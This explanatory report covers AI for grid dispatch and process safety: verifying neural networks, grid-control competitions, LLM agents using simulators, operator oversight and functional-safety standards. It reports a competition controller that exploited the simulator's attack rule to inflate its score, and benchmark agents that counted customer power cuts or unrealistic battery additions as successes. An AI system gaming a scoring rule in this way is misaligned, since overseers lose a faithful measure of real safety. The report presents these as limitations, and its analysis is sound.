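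But the margin has to cover the worst error, not just a typical one. If that error were 30 MW, covering it would raise the cost by $900 an hour, or 28%. A large enough margin may leave no dispatch that meets demand. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) calculates how far engineers can tighten the limits before this happens, and how large a neural network they need to guarantee feasible answers.

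A second approach is projection, which replaces an infeasible dispatch $\hat p$ with the nearest feasible one:

$$\min_p \; \lVert p - \hat p \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the original limits}$$

If the network proposes 55 and 44 MW for the city, the total is 1 MW short. Projection adds half a megawatt to each plant. The new dispatch is feasible but costs $3,335, which is 4.2% more than the optimum, because projection finds the nearest feasible dispatch rather than the cheapest.

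For the DC problem, projection has the same constraints as the original problem and may take about as long to solve. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a faster approach, which builds the repair into the network and trains both together so that the network learns to produce dispatches that are still low-cost after the repair. For AC grids, *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) uses a network to correct a DC solution and then restores the AC limits. In tests on grids with 118 and 9,241 buses, this method was 40 times as fast as a conventional solver, with costs within 1% of the optimum. The average violation was about $10^{-4}$, but a low average again does not rule out rare large violations.

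The third option is to check each dispatch and use a conventional solver when one fails. This needs no proof about the network, since the operator relies only on the check and the solver. The solver can start from the rejected dispatch, which may save time.

A dispatch can pass a limit check and still be needlessly expensive. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) concerns networks that also predict a second set of values, which give a lower bound on the minimum cost. If that bound is $3,120 an hour and the proposed dispatch costs $3,260, the dispatch costs at most 4.5% more than the minimum. If that is too much, the operator can send the problem to the solver.

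### Does checking use up the time saved?

Checking can greatly reduce how many times faster a network is than a conventional solver, yet lose very little of the time saved. Suppose a conventional solver needs 10 seconds for the 793-bus AC problem. At the speeds Giraud and colleagues measured, the voltage-predicting network would take 0.17 milliseconds, and the other design would take 71 milliseconds, including the power-flow calculation. The second design takes about 430 times as long as the first but still saves 9.93 of the 10 seconds. Its power-flow calculation also provides the voltages and line flows, which software can compare with their limits almost instantly.

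Failed checks are more costly. If a checked dispatch is $s$ times as fast as the solver and a share $r$ of dispatches fail and go to the solver, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{1/s + r}$$

With $s = 140$, the overall speed-up is 58 if 1% of proposed dispatches fail, 17.5 if 5% fail and less than 5 if 20% fail. More may fail in an emergency, when the grid is less like the training data.

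Even the middle figure is very useful for a large study. Solving 10,000 cases one after another would take almost 28 hours with the solver alone and about 1.6 hours with the network and a 5% failure rate. The benefit is much less clear for a single urgent decision. If the network's dispatch fails, the total time including the solver is 10.07 seconds, slightly longer than using the solver from the start. An operator who has 15 seconds could use the solver alone. If only 5 seconds are available, the operator needs a faster fallback than the solver, such as keeping the current dispatch if it is still within limits.

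Engineers complete proofs about the whole neural network before it starts running, so the proofs don't slow down individual decisions. Five hours of calculation is reasonable for a network that will run unchanged for months.

### What a proof covers

Such a proof applies to one trained network, one range of inputs and one model of the grid. Venzke and colleagues excluded demands above 100% of the normal maximum because the DC problem then often had no solution without cutting off customers. A heatwave could push demand above that level. Software can easily compare each load with the verified range and switch to the solver when any load is outside it.

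A change in topology (which lines are in service) is harder to deal with. If a line fails, the matrix $\Phi$ changes and the old proof no longer applies. A grid also has to survive any single failure, so engineers would need to check the flows after each one. For the 118-bus grid, which has 186 lines, this would take about 15 hours at the average laptop time of 4.8 minutes per case. Some neural networks also choose which lines to switch. For these, *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) calculates the most demand that operators might have to cut off because of those choices.

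The proof also assumes that the measured demands are correct. Suppose the city's meters read 100 MW but the true demand is 110 MW. The network proposes 60 MW from the distant plant and 40 MW from the other, which is correct for that reading. If the distant plant then automatically supplies the missing 10 MW, its line carries 70 MW and is overloaded. The proof is still valid, but only for a demand of 100 MW. A DC proof also leaves out voltages, so a dispatch that passes it can still cause a voltage violation.

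Verification programs can themselves contain errors. The 2026 competition recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. It recorded none from Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months using an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

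Finally, retraining changes the network's weights, so engineers have to repeat the verification each time. Chen, Bose and Zhang, in *Physics-Informed Gradient Estimation for Accelerating Deep Learning based AC-OPF*, argue that renewable energy and varying grid conditions make frequent updates necessary. Giraud and colleagues needed 28 hours to train their voltage-predicting network for 793 buses with the worst-case penalty, so they could not have retrained it daily on the same equipment.

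## AI assistants in grid control rooms

A proof of a neural network's worst-case behaviour no longer applies when a line goes out of service, which is often when operators most need advice. Developers of control-room assistants therefore rely mainly on simulation. The software tests each proposed action on a simulated copy of the grid and recommends it only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from competitions and test grids, and very little comes from working control rooms.

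### Learning to Run a Power Network

In 2019, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that a program that learns by trial and error cannot practise on a real grid. Competitors therefore train their programs on a simulator called Grid2Op.

Each program, or agent, controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand and weather change and lines fail. In the 2026 round, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its current exceeds twice the limit. The power it carried then shifts to other lines, which may also overload. The scenario ends early if the simulator can no longer find a workable state for the grid.

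The agent can switch lines on or off. It can also divide the lines, generators and customers connected to a substation between two conducting bars, which reroutes power. A substation with ten connections allows up to 512 arrangements. The agent can also change the output of generators, hold back wind or solar power, and charge or discharge storage. These last three measures usually cost money, while switching costs very little.

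Before it acts, the agent can test an action in the simulator, which applies it to a copy of the grid and predicts the resulting power flows using a forecast of demand and renewable output. The agent can test many actions this way and then carry out the best one, or none. The actual result can still differ from the simulation, because the forecast may be wrong or a line may fail unexpectedly.

In the first round, the score added up the spare capacity on the lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The 2026 score runs from −100 to 100, with 80% based on operating costs, including the cost of a blackout, and 20% on the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. An agent that does nothing gets 0 for operating costs.

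The 2019 competition used a grid with only 20 lines and 5 generators. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the winning team first trained its agent to imitate examples, then used deep Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-term value. For 2020, the organisers added unpredictable renewable output and sudden line failures. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes these as two important problems for future grids. A team of machine-learning researchers with no background in power grids won that year. By 2022, the grid had grown to 118 substations and 186 lines.

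The 2021 round, labelled "Trust", also required agents to warn an operator when they expected to fail. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists the leading entry's method as a mix of different modes, but its table doesn't report how often the warnings were right. The accuracy of the warnings matters as much to an operator as the agent's score. Suppose an agent fails in 19 of 208 one-week scenarios, as one controller did in 2026. If it warns of 17 of these failures but also gives one false warning a week, only about 1 warning in 13 is real. Warnings also have to come early enough for the operator to act, and a warning one step ahead leaves only five minutes.

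### The 2026 challenge

The latest round of the competition is part of AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper from the project, envisages assistants that recommend actions to operators, which avoids the need for full automation. In the competition, the agent runs the grid alone for a week, so its ability to assist an operator is not tested.

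*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) describes one of the leading entries. The controller uses quick approximations to pick promising actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and carries out the best combination. It completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios (91%), with a score of 64.4. In an earlier phase it had completed 184 of 208 but scored 72.9, and the team has not yet found out why. The controller was fast enough, taking less than 0.77 seconds for 99% of decisions and 10.2 seconds for the slowest.

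The team also switched off parts of the controller to see which ones mattered, using 764 scenarios on its own computers.

| Controller | Scenarios completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an existing optimisation program | 631 |
| Without the longer simulation for overloaded lines | 688 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |

OptimCVXPY is useful as part of the controller, but it did more harm than good on its own. Most of its failures occurred because it proposed changes in generation that the power plants could not deliver. The controller checks these proposals in simulation before they take effect. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of that check, because the full controller has many other parts.

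The controller contains no learned decision rule. The team tried several, and none gave a detectable improvement. One neural network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. These results apply only to the models the team tried, but they show that a simple method of proposing actions can do well if a good simulation screens the proposals.

One of the controller's successful rules exploits the way the competition's software simulates attacks. The software attacks lines at random intervals, but it cancels an attack if another of the region's 6 to 10 vulnerable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. Without this rule, attacks across the 764 scenarios rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed scenarios fell from 706 to 679. Disconnecting one line would not protect the rest of a region from a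 real storm, so this part of the score does not measure safety on a real grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that a different attacker could exploit the disconnected lines.

### Testing an action on a copy of the grid

Suppose line Y carries 105 MW but has a limit of 100 MW, and an assistant proposes opening line X to relieve it. A full check has five steps:

1. The software copies the current state of the grid, including the output of each generator and the list of lines in service.
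2. It opens line X in the copy.
3. It solves the power-flow equations. Line Y falls to 95 MW, while line Z rises from 60 to 80 MW. Both are now below their limit of 100 MW.
4. It removes each remaining line and generator in turn, as the single-failure rule requires. If line W failed, line Z would carry 110 MW.
5. It therefore rejects the action or amends it. Moving 25 MW of generation from one power plant to another takes 15 MW off line Z, which would then carry 95 MW after the loss of W. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 for the amended action, because the change in generation may cause an overload elsewhere.

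The fourth step takes most of the time. On a grid with 186 lines, opening one leaves 185 possible line failures to test. At 10 milliseconds each, the tests take nearly 2 seconds per action, or about a minute and a half for 50 actions. An assistant can save time by fully testing only its best few candidates. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration that ran contingency analysis on the states its suggestions would produce and still gave recommendations in less than a second.

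Krame Kadurha and colleagues mostly leave out the fourth step. Their simulations include announced outages and, in some cases, the most likely failure, but not every possible failure, so an action can pass even if one more failure would cause an overload. Because ten minutes is a short horizon, the controller simulates 40 minutes when a line is already overloaded and the chosen action does not seem to hold.

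GridOptions, which the grid operator TenneT introduced in the Netherlands, is a rare example of such a tool in practice. It suggests substation configurations that would relieve overloaded lines. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), its results show that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. The tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything but planning the next day. Planning ahead gives operators time to study its suggestions, but their check depends on a forecast of the next day's weather. Operators keep full control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the use of such tools in control rooms as still "in its infancy".

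### When the copy is wrong

If the list of lines in service is wrong, the simulation tests the action on the wrong grid. MISO had this problem in 2003, and a similar one occurred in the 2026 competition. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller uses factors that estimate how flows shift when a line opens or a generator changes its output. On the competition's computers, it kept calculating these factors for the grid's original layout, even after the layout changed. The controller still did well, perhaps because most actions then had to pass a full simulation.

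A forecast error can use up a small margin. In the example, line Z has 5 MW to spare after the loss of W. If wind farms produced 30 MW less than forecast and a quarter of the replacement power flowed through Z, the line would be 2.5 MW over its limit. The software can cover the plausible range, as with the tank level, by repeating the check with low, expected and high wind and accepting only actions that pass all three.

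The limits can also be wrong. If weak wind cools line Z less than its rating assumes, its true limit might be 90 MW, but the check would still approve 95 MW. An ordinary power-flow calculation describes the grid only after it has settled. It cannot show whether generators would fall out of step with one another in the first second after a fault. Checking that requires a separate dynamic simulation.

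Operators can catch some of these errors by comparing the simulation's predictions with later meter readings. If the simulation predicted 95 MW on line Y and the meter settles at 102 MW, something in the simulation is wrong, and the next recommendation is suspect too. The software can run this test without acting on the grid. Every five minutes, it can predict the flows five minutes ahead, which gives 288 tests a day. Good results would be evidence that the list of lines and the short-term forecast are accurate. They would be weaker evidence that the simulation correctly predicts what happens after a failure, since most days have none.

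### Language models that call a simulator

A language model can take an operator's question in plain words, choose a suitable calculation and explain the result. But it can make up a number that looks just like a calculated one. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that an assistant report a numerical result only if a trusted program produced it and it passed an explicit check.

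Some of the best-known systems are still designs. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduces eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). It combines a language model, specialised AI agents, software to coordinate the agents, and a digital twin of the grid. The operator's display would change with the answer to each question. NREL calls for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight, but none of the report's five stated contributions is an experiment. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents working software that lets language models run a grid simulator, and a plan for evaluating such systems.

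*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could fix faults on three test networks of up to 69 buses when a simulator checked their proposals. The model wrote a plan, other software carried it out on a copy of the network, and a rollback undid any plan that did not improve the grid. Four models resolved every fault, but the models were allowed to add batteries anywhere, and most did so often. That may be reasonable in a planning study, but control room operators cannot install new batteries within seconds.

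Rojas and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 39 scenarios, using grids with 14, 30 and 57 buses. Their GridDebugAgent could propose an action, run the power-flow calculation and try again. It removed every violation in 17 scenarios, compared with 3 for the same model with one attempt and no simulator. Total violations fell from 497 to 237. The agent succeeded in 8 of 13 scenarios on the smallest grid but only 3 of 13 on the largest, where it often ran out of attempts. The permitted actions included cutting customers' power, so some customers may have lost power even in scenarios counted as successes.

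In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on two simulated process plants, one that mixed liquids from several tanks and one that was a chemical reactor. Monitoring software identified the fault, the model proposed a response, and a simulation tested that response. If the response failed, the model received the reason and could try again. If every attempt failed, a fixed procedure took over, and the team counted the run as a failure.

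| Experiment | Model | Trials | Success | Rejected or invalid proposals | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Agent | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Not stated | 100% | Not stated | From under 6 s to over 16 s |
| Grid-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not stated | 63% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grid-Agent | GPT-4.1-nano | Not stated | 44% | Not stated | Not stated |
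| GridDebugAgent | GPT-4o | 39 | 44% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mixing plant | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 100% | None | 31–36 s |
| Mixing plant | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 82% | In 9 of 10 runs with a weakened pump | 33–51 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 93% | About 2 per run with a stuck cooling valve | 51–54 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 77% | In 6 of 10 runs with a stuck cooling valve | 37–51 s |

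The mixing-plant figures cover the five faults that Vyas and colleagues report separately. Their total of 60 runs per model probably includes 10 without a fault.

Feedback from the simulator did not correct every mistake. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini selected all the right equipment but often switched on the weakened pump too. Of its 184 commands to switch something on, 71 were wrong. Nine runs needed a correction, and only four succeeded. With the stuck cooling valve, all six runs that needed a correction failed. In the failed runs, the simulation kept the bad proposals from the plant, but the model could not produce a good one.

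The checks on these plants ran under favourable conditions, because the software already had the fault identified and both the plant and its digital twin were simulations. Vyas and colleagues point out that a twin can test responses only to faults that someone has modelled. Even 30 seconds is too slow for some grid faults, though it would fit within the five-minute steps of RTE's competitions.

All these models are old, so their success rates may understate what current ones can do. Somewhat newer models still needed a solver for the arithmetic. Rojas and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 calculate power flows on four grids, with 40 random variations of each. On the 118-bus grid, the models' estimates without a solver were off by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line. With a solver, the error was less than 0.003 MW, and the models reported the solver's results correctly.

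A solver does not help a language model decide what to calculate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double outages using only 80 simulations. GPT-5.5 found an average of 6 across eight variants of a 39-bus grid. A simple rule that tested outages of the most heavily loaded lines found about 10, and random choice found between 1 and 2. The language models could also have adjusted generation to reduce the danger, but none tried.

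The test exposed failures that have little to do with electricity. An older model, Command-R, found some severe outages but submitted a final report in only one of the eight variants. In a control room, the operator would not have heard about any outages it found in the other seven. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) extends this kind of test to the first moments after a fault. Six models each had ten sessions to choose and simulate the three most critical faults.

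### Operators and machine-learning advice

An assistant can give good advice and still make an operator's decisions worse, for example by taking up time or discouraging independent checks. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure such effects. The study used ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends how to prevent overloads found by contingency analysis.

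The researchers record how long the operator takes, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far equipment remains outside its limits. Questionnaires cover trust and workload, and a chest strap measures variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. The researchers need several measures because many plans can solve the same problem, so they cannot just count right answers. A short completion time also does not necessarily mean the operator did well, because an operator can finish quickly by approving everything the assistant suggests.

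Wenskovitch and colleagues' pilot had only one participant, so it could reveal problems with the tool and the method, but not whether advice improves operators' decisions in general. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) had 92 participants in a simulated chemical control room, split into four groups of 23 with different levels of support, one of which included AI advice. Their average age was 25, so the results may not apply to experienced operators. A study with groups of 23 can also miss important differences. For example, if 16 people in one group and 12 in another spotted a wrong recommendation, the gap could easily be due to chance.

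Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Most of the evidence on it comes from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to help them label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

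Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Grid operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so the result for 2,784 online labellers probably overstates the operators' bias on a quiet day. But the labellers corrected fewer errors when checking took more effort, and checking a recommendation takes more effort during an emergency because so much else needs attention.

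### How many recommendations can an operator check?

If an assistant made one recommendation every five minutes, an operator would receive 144 in a 12-hour shift. Checking each one carefully for three minutes would take more than seven hours. If the assistant offered three alternatives each time and each took two minutes to check, the operator would need six minutes for every five-minute interval and would fall behind immediately.

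For a single emergency, the number of plans an operator can examine is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{T - t_{\text{found}} - t_{\text{act}}}{t_{\text{check}}} \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the time limit, $t_{\text{found}}$ the time before the software finds the problem and makes a recommendation, $t_{\text{act}}$ the time needed to carry out a plan, and $t_{\text{check}}$ the time to check one. The brackets mean rounding down. With a limit of 30 minutes, a problem found after 5, 10 minutes for switching and 4 minutes per check, the operator can examine three plans. If the software finds the problem after 20 minutes, there is no time to check any.

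Unusual recommendations take longer to check, even when they are right. AEP's unusually large request for relief caused such a delay in 2003, and an assistant that finds solutions people would not have thought of will regularly cause similar delays.

### What helps people notice a wrong recommendation

Operators benefit most from information they can check against a source other than the assistant. In the example with lines X, Y and Z, the display might read: "Open X and move 25 MW. Z would reach 95% of its limit if W failed. Data from 14:02. Lines out of service: none." An operator who knows that a repair crew disconnected a line at 13:50 can see that the last entry is wrong without doing any electrical calculation. An explanation such as "this relieves congestion on Y" would not help, because it sounds equally plausible whether or not that line is connected.

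The display should also show the simulated result of doing nothing and of the next-best plan. If opening line X lowers the worst overload by only 1 MW more than a routine change in generation, the operator may sensibly prefer the generation change because it is familiar. If the assistant is a language model, each number it gives should link to the calculation that produced it.

Checking also has to be easy. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation, operators have an incentive to approve. A button that tests a changed assumption, such as another line out of service, would let the operator look for an error in seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. In a control room, that could mean showing how often the assistant's recent predictions matched meter readings, with separate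 figures for normal days and days with major outages.

### When human approval is worth having

The best argument for human approval is that operators have information the simulator lacks. They may have heard about a fire near a line, or distrust a meter that has been unreliable before. They can also refuse an action that satisfies every programmed limit but makes no sense. These advantages largely disappear if the operator looks only at the assistant's screen, because a wrong list of lines then causes errors in both the simulation and the operator's check.

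Approval can also become routine. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recommendations that pass the simulation is wrong. At 144 recommendations a shift, the operator would see a wrong one about once every seven shifts. If the operator carefully examines a random tenth of the recommendations and notices 70% of the errors among them, the operator would stop only 7% of the wrong recommendations, although the log would record a qualified person's approval for every action.

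The same effort could achieve more if the software selected the riskiest recommendations for review. If the 15 most unusual ones in each shift contained 60% of the errors, careful review would stop 42% of all wrong recommendations. The operator could let the software carry out the rest within narrow limits, with a tested fallback. This is less reassuring than requiring a person to approve everything, but it better reflects what a person can check. It depends on the software identifying unusual recommendations correctly, so the operator should also review a few ordinary ones at random.

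Having operators approve each suggestion makes more sense for a tool like GridOptions, which plans for the next day, because they have time to compare its suggestions, call the people responsible for maintenance and run further simulations. For decisions that must take effect within a few minutes, the utility should measure how long checking takes and count approval as a safeguard only if operators have enough time to check.

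A utility can test whether operators check an AI assistant's recommendations by including known errors in exercises on a training simulator. The approval rate is not enough to show this. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who catches every error will approve 99.9% of them, nearly the same share as an operator who has stopped reading. If operators notice 14 of 20 errors in the exercise, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 88%. The utility can then repeat the exercise with fewer recommendations per hour or a different display to see whether operators notice more errors.

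## AI in safety functions under IEC standards and the EU AI Act

Process-safety engineers want to know how often each safeguard will fail when the plant needs it, which is hard to determine for AI. For example, if cooling fails in a heated vessel where a chemical reaction produces a toxic gas, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst. Before an AI system can count as protection against this, the plant has to show how rarely the system would fail to act, and that the other safeguards would not fail along with it.

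### Layers of protection

The controller normally keeps the vessel's pressure at its setpoint. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm alerts the operator, who can turn down the heat. If it keeps rising, a safety instrumented system automatically shuts off the heat and the feed. Many vessels also have a spring-loaded relief valve. Engineers call each independent safeguard a layer of protection.

This example assumes that the plant relies on two automatic layers, because a relief valve would release the toxic gas. One is a conventional trip, a safety instrumented system that acts when the pressure reaches a fixed value. The other is an AI system that predicts the pressure and stops the feed if the predicted pressure exceeds the limit.

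A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst no more than 0.00001 times a year. The layers together may then fail with a probability of at most

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\text{tolerable rate}}{\text{demand rate}} = \frac{0.00001}{0.1} = 0.0001$$

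This is a 10,000-fold reduction in risk. Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would provide it, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

For a conventional trip, much of the PFD comes from faults that nobody notices until the trip has to act. If a shut-off valve seizes 0.02 times a year on average and technicians test it once a year, a seized valve stays undetected for about six months. Its average PFD is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

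### Safety integrity levels

The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *AI at work* (2021) describes it as the basic standard for functional safety and IEC 61511 as the version for the process industry. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs). For safeguards that have to act less than about once a year, the levels correspond to these probabilities:

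| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that engineers can work out the target safety integrity level (SIL) for an AI system in the same way as for any other, because the hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box. They need different evidence to show that the AI system meets that target.

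In addition to a probability, a SIL involves IEC 61508's requirements for how engineers specify, design, test and change a system, because some failures don't happen at random. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar.

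A trained model's errors are mostly of this kind. If its training data includes no slow pressure rises at low temperature, the model may miss every such rise, however often technicians test the valve. The formula for the seized valve does not apply to these errors.

### When two layers share a sensor

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the trip and the AI system use the same pressure sensor, and 5% of one layer's failures also disable the other. With $p$ as the PFD of each layer and $\beta$ as the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is about

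$$(1-\beta)^2 p^2 + \beta p = 0.00009 + 0.0005 \approx 0.0006$$

The vessel would burst about once in 17,000 years, six times as often as the target of once in 100,000 years. Improving the AI would hardly help, because the failures shared by the two layers contribute 0.0005, which is enough on its own to miss the target by a factor of five.

Separate sensors are the obvious remedy, but if both connect to the vessel through narrow pipes, the same sticky residue can block them. If separation cuts the shared fraction from 5% to 1%, the combined probability is still about 0.0002, twice the target. To meet the target, the plant would also have to improve each layer to about one failure in 160 demands or add a third layer that works differently.

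An AI system can also be connected to the trip in less visible ways. Its developers may have trained it on years of readings from the trip's sensor, so it may have learned that sensor's errors even if it now uses its own sensor. The AI system and the trip may close the same valve. If a technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument, both will give wrong readings.

AI can also increase the protection a plant needs. Suppose the company lets another model choose the pressure setpoint to raise production, and dangerous pressure rises become three times as frequent. The plant then needs a 30,000-fold risk reduction instead of a 10,000-fold one, even though its safety layers have not changed. If the setpoint model and the AI safety layer also share a sensor, one false low reading can both cause the pressure to rise and prevent the safety layer from stopping it.

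### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the AI system passes $n$ tests without a failure. If its true PFD were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty successful tests support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10 demands, 300 support one in 100, and 3,000 support one in 1,000. If one test fails, the one-in-1,000 claim needs about 4,700 tests. At one real demand per vessel every ten years, 3,000 demands would take 30,000 vessel-years, so most of the tests have to come from simulations or test rigs.

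The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Engineers could generate 3,000 simulated emergencies by taking 30 faults and varying each one 100 times. If the model handles either all variations of a fault or none, the simulations count as only 30 independent tests, which support a PFD no lower than 0.1.

The tests also have to resemble real demands and include each type in the proportion in which it occurs. Suppose 2% of real pressure rises have a cause that nobody simulated, such as contaminated feed, and the model misses half of that 2%. Those misses add 0.01 to the PFD, ten times the limit that 3,000 successful tests seemed to establish.

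Even a representative set of tests covers the plant only as it was at the time. A new catalyst may speed up the reaction, so the pressure rises faster than in any test. If engineers retrain the model to allow for this, the old test results are for a different model. They may be able to repeat 3,000 simulations in a night, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes them all, a perfect score is weak evidence that it will handle new cases. ISO/IEC raise a related problem with models that go on learning in use, whose behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

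*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why testing alone cannot support the strongest reliability claims. A critical aircraft system is allowed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Failure-free testing supports a stronger claim when there are other reasons to trust the design. If all we know is that a system has run for $n$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without one is about 50%. But if engineers were already 95% confident, from examining the design, that the system had no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would probably run for another $10n$ hours without failing. Trained neural networks are usually too opaque to examine this way, so an AI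 layer needs more testing than a conventional trip to support the same claim.

### What ISO and IEC advise

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in designing safety functions. It offers advice rather than requirements, although the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as an Indian Standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

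The report sorts AI by usage level and technology class, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. The usage level describes the AI's role and runs from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The technology class describes how far existing safety standards can deal with the AI. Engineers can develop and review a class I system fully with existing methods, a class II system only partly, and a class III system not at all.

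On the vessel, a neural network that shuts off the feed by itself would be near the A1 end, and probably not in class I. If it only displayed a forecast and could not affect the trip, it would be at level D.

TR 5469 also suggests three arrangements for containing an AI system's errors. A conventional backup can take over when a detector finds a problem, as in the Simplex architecture. A supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe set of actions. Several models can vote, although models trained on the same data may be wrong at the same time.

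Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, their system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They place the system at level D because the shutdown has its own conventional logic and works whatever the AI predicts.

The AI and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors. This does not weaken the shutdown, and it is acceptable as long as the plant never counts the AI's early warning as a second layer of protection, because a failed sensor could disable both the warning and the shutdown.

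The system's accuracy also suits an advisory role better than a protective one. The average error in the predicted hydrogen concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If these are fractions of the air by volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4% at which hydrogen becomes flammable. The team tested the system on data from an open-ended rectangular channel because it knew of no open dataset for the space around a ship's tank connections.

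TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, will contain actual requirements. Engineers should use its first part together with the existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft, so plant operators who want to put a neural network inside a safety function have no finished international standard written for that purpose.

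### Guarding the model or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should trust the AI itself as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can be understood and assured separately. They call this the dependability perspective. In their view, strong assurance requires engineers to understand why a component works as well as test it. Engineers cannot yet do this for machine learning, so justified confidence has to come from something other than the AI.

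If the vessel's limit is 16 bar, a simple guard can cut off the heat and feed at 14 bar. It needs a pressure sensor, a comparison and a valve, and engineers can examine all three. If the guard and a second conventional layer together provide the 10,000-fold reduction, the plant's safety case does not depend on whether the AI's predictions are right.

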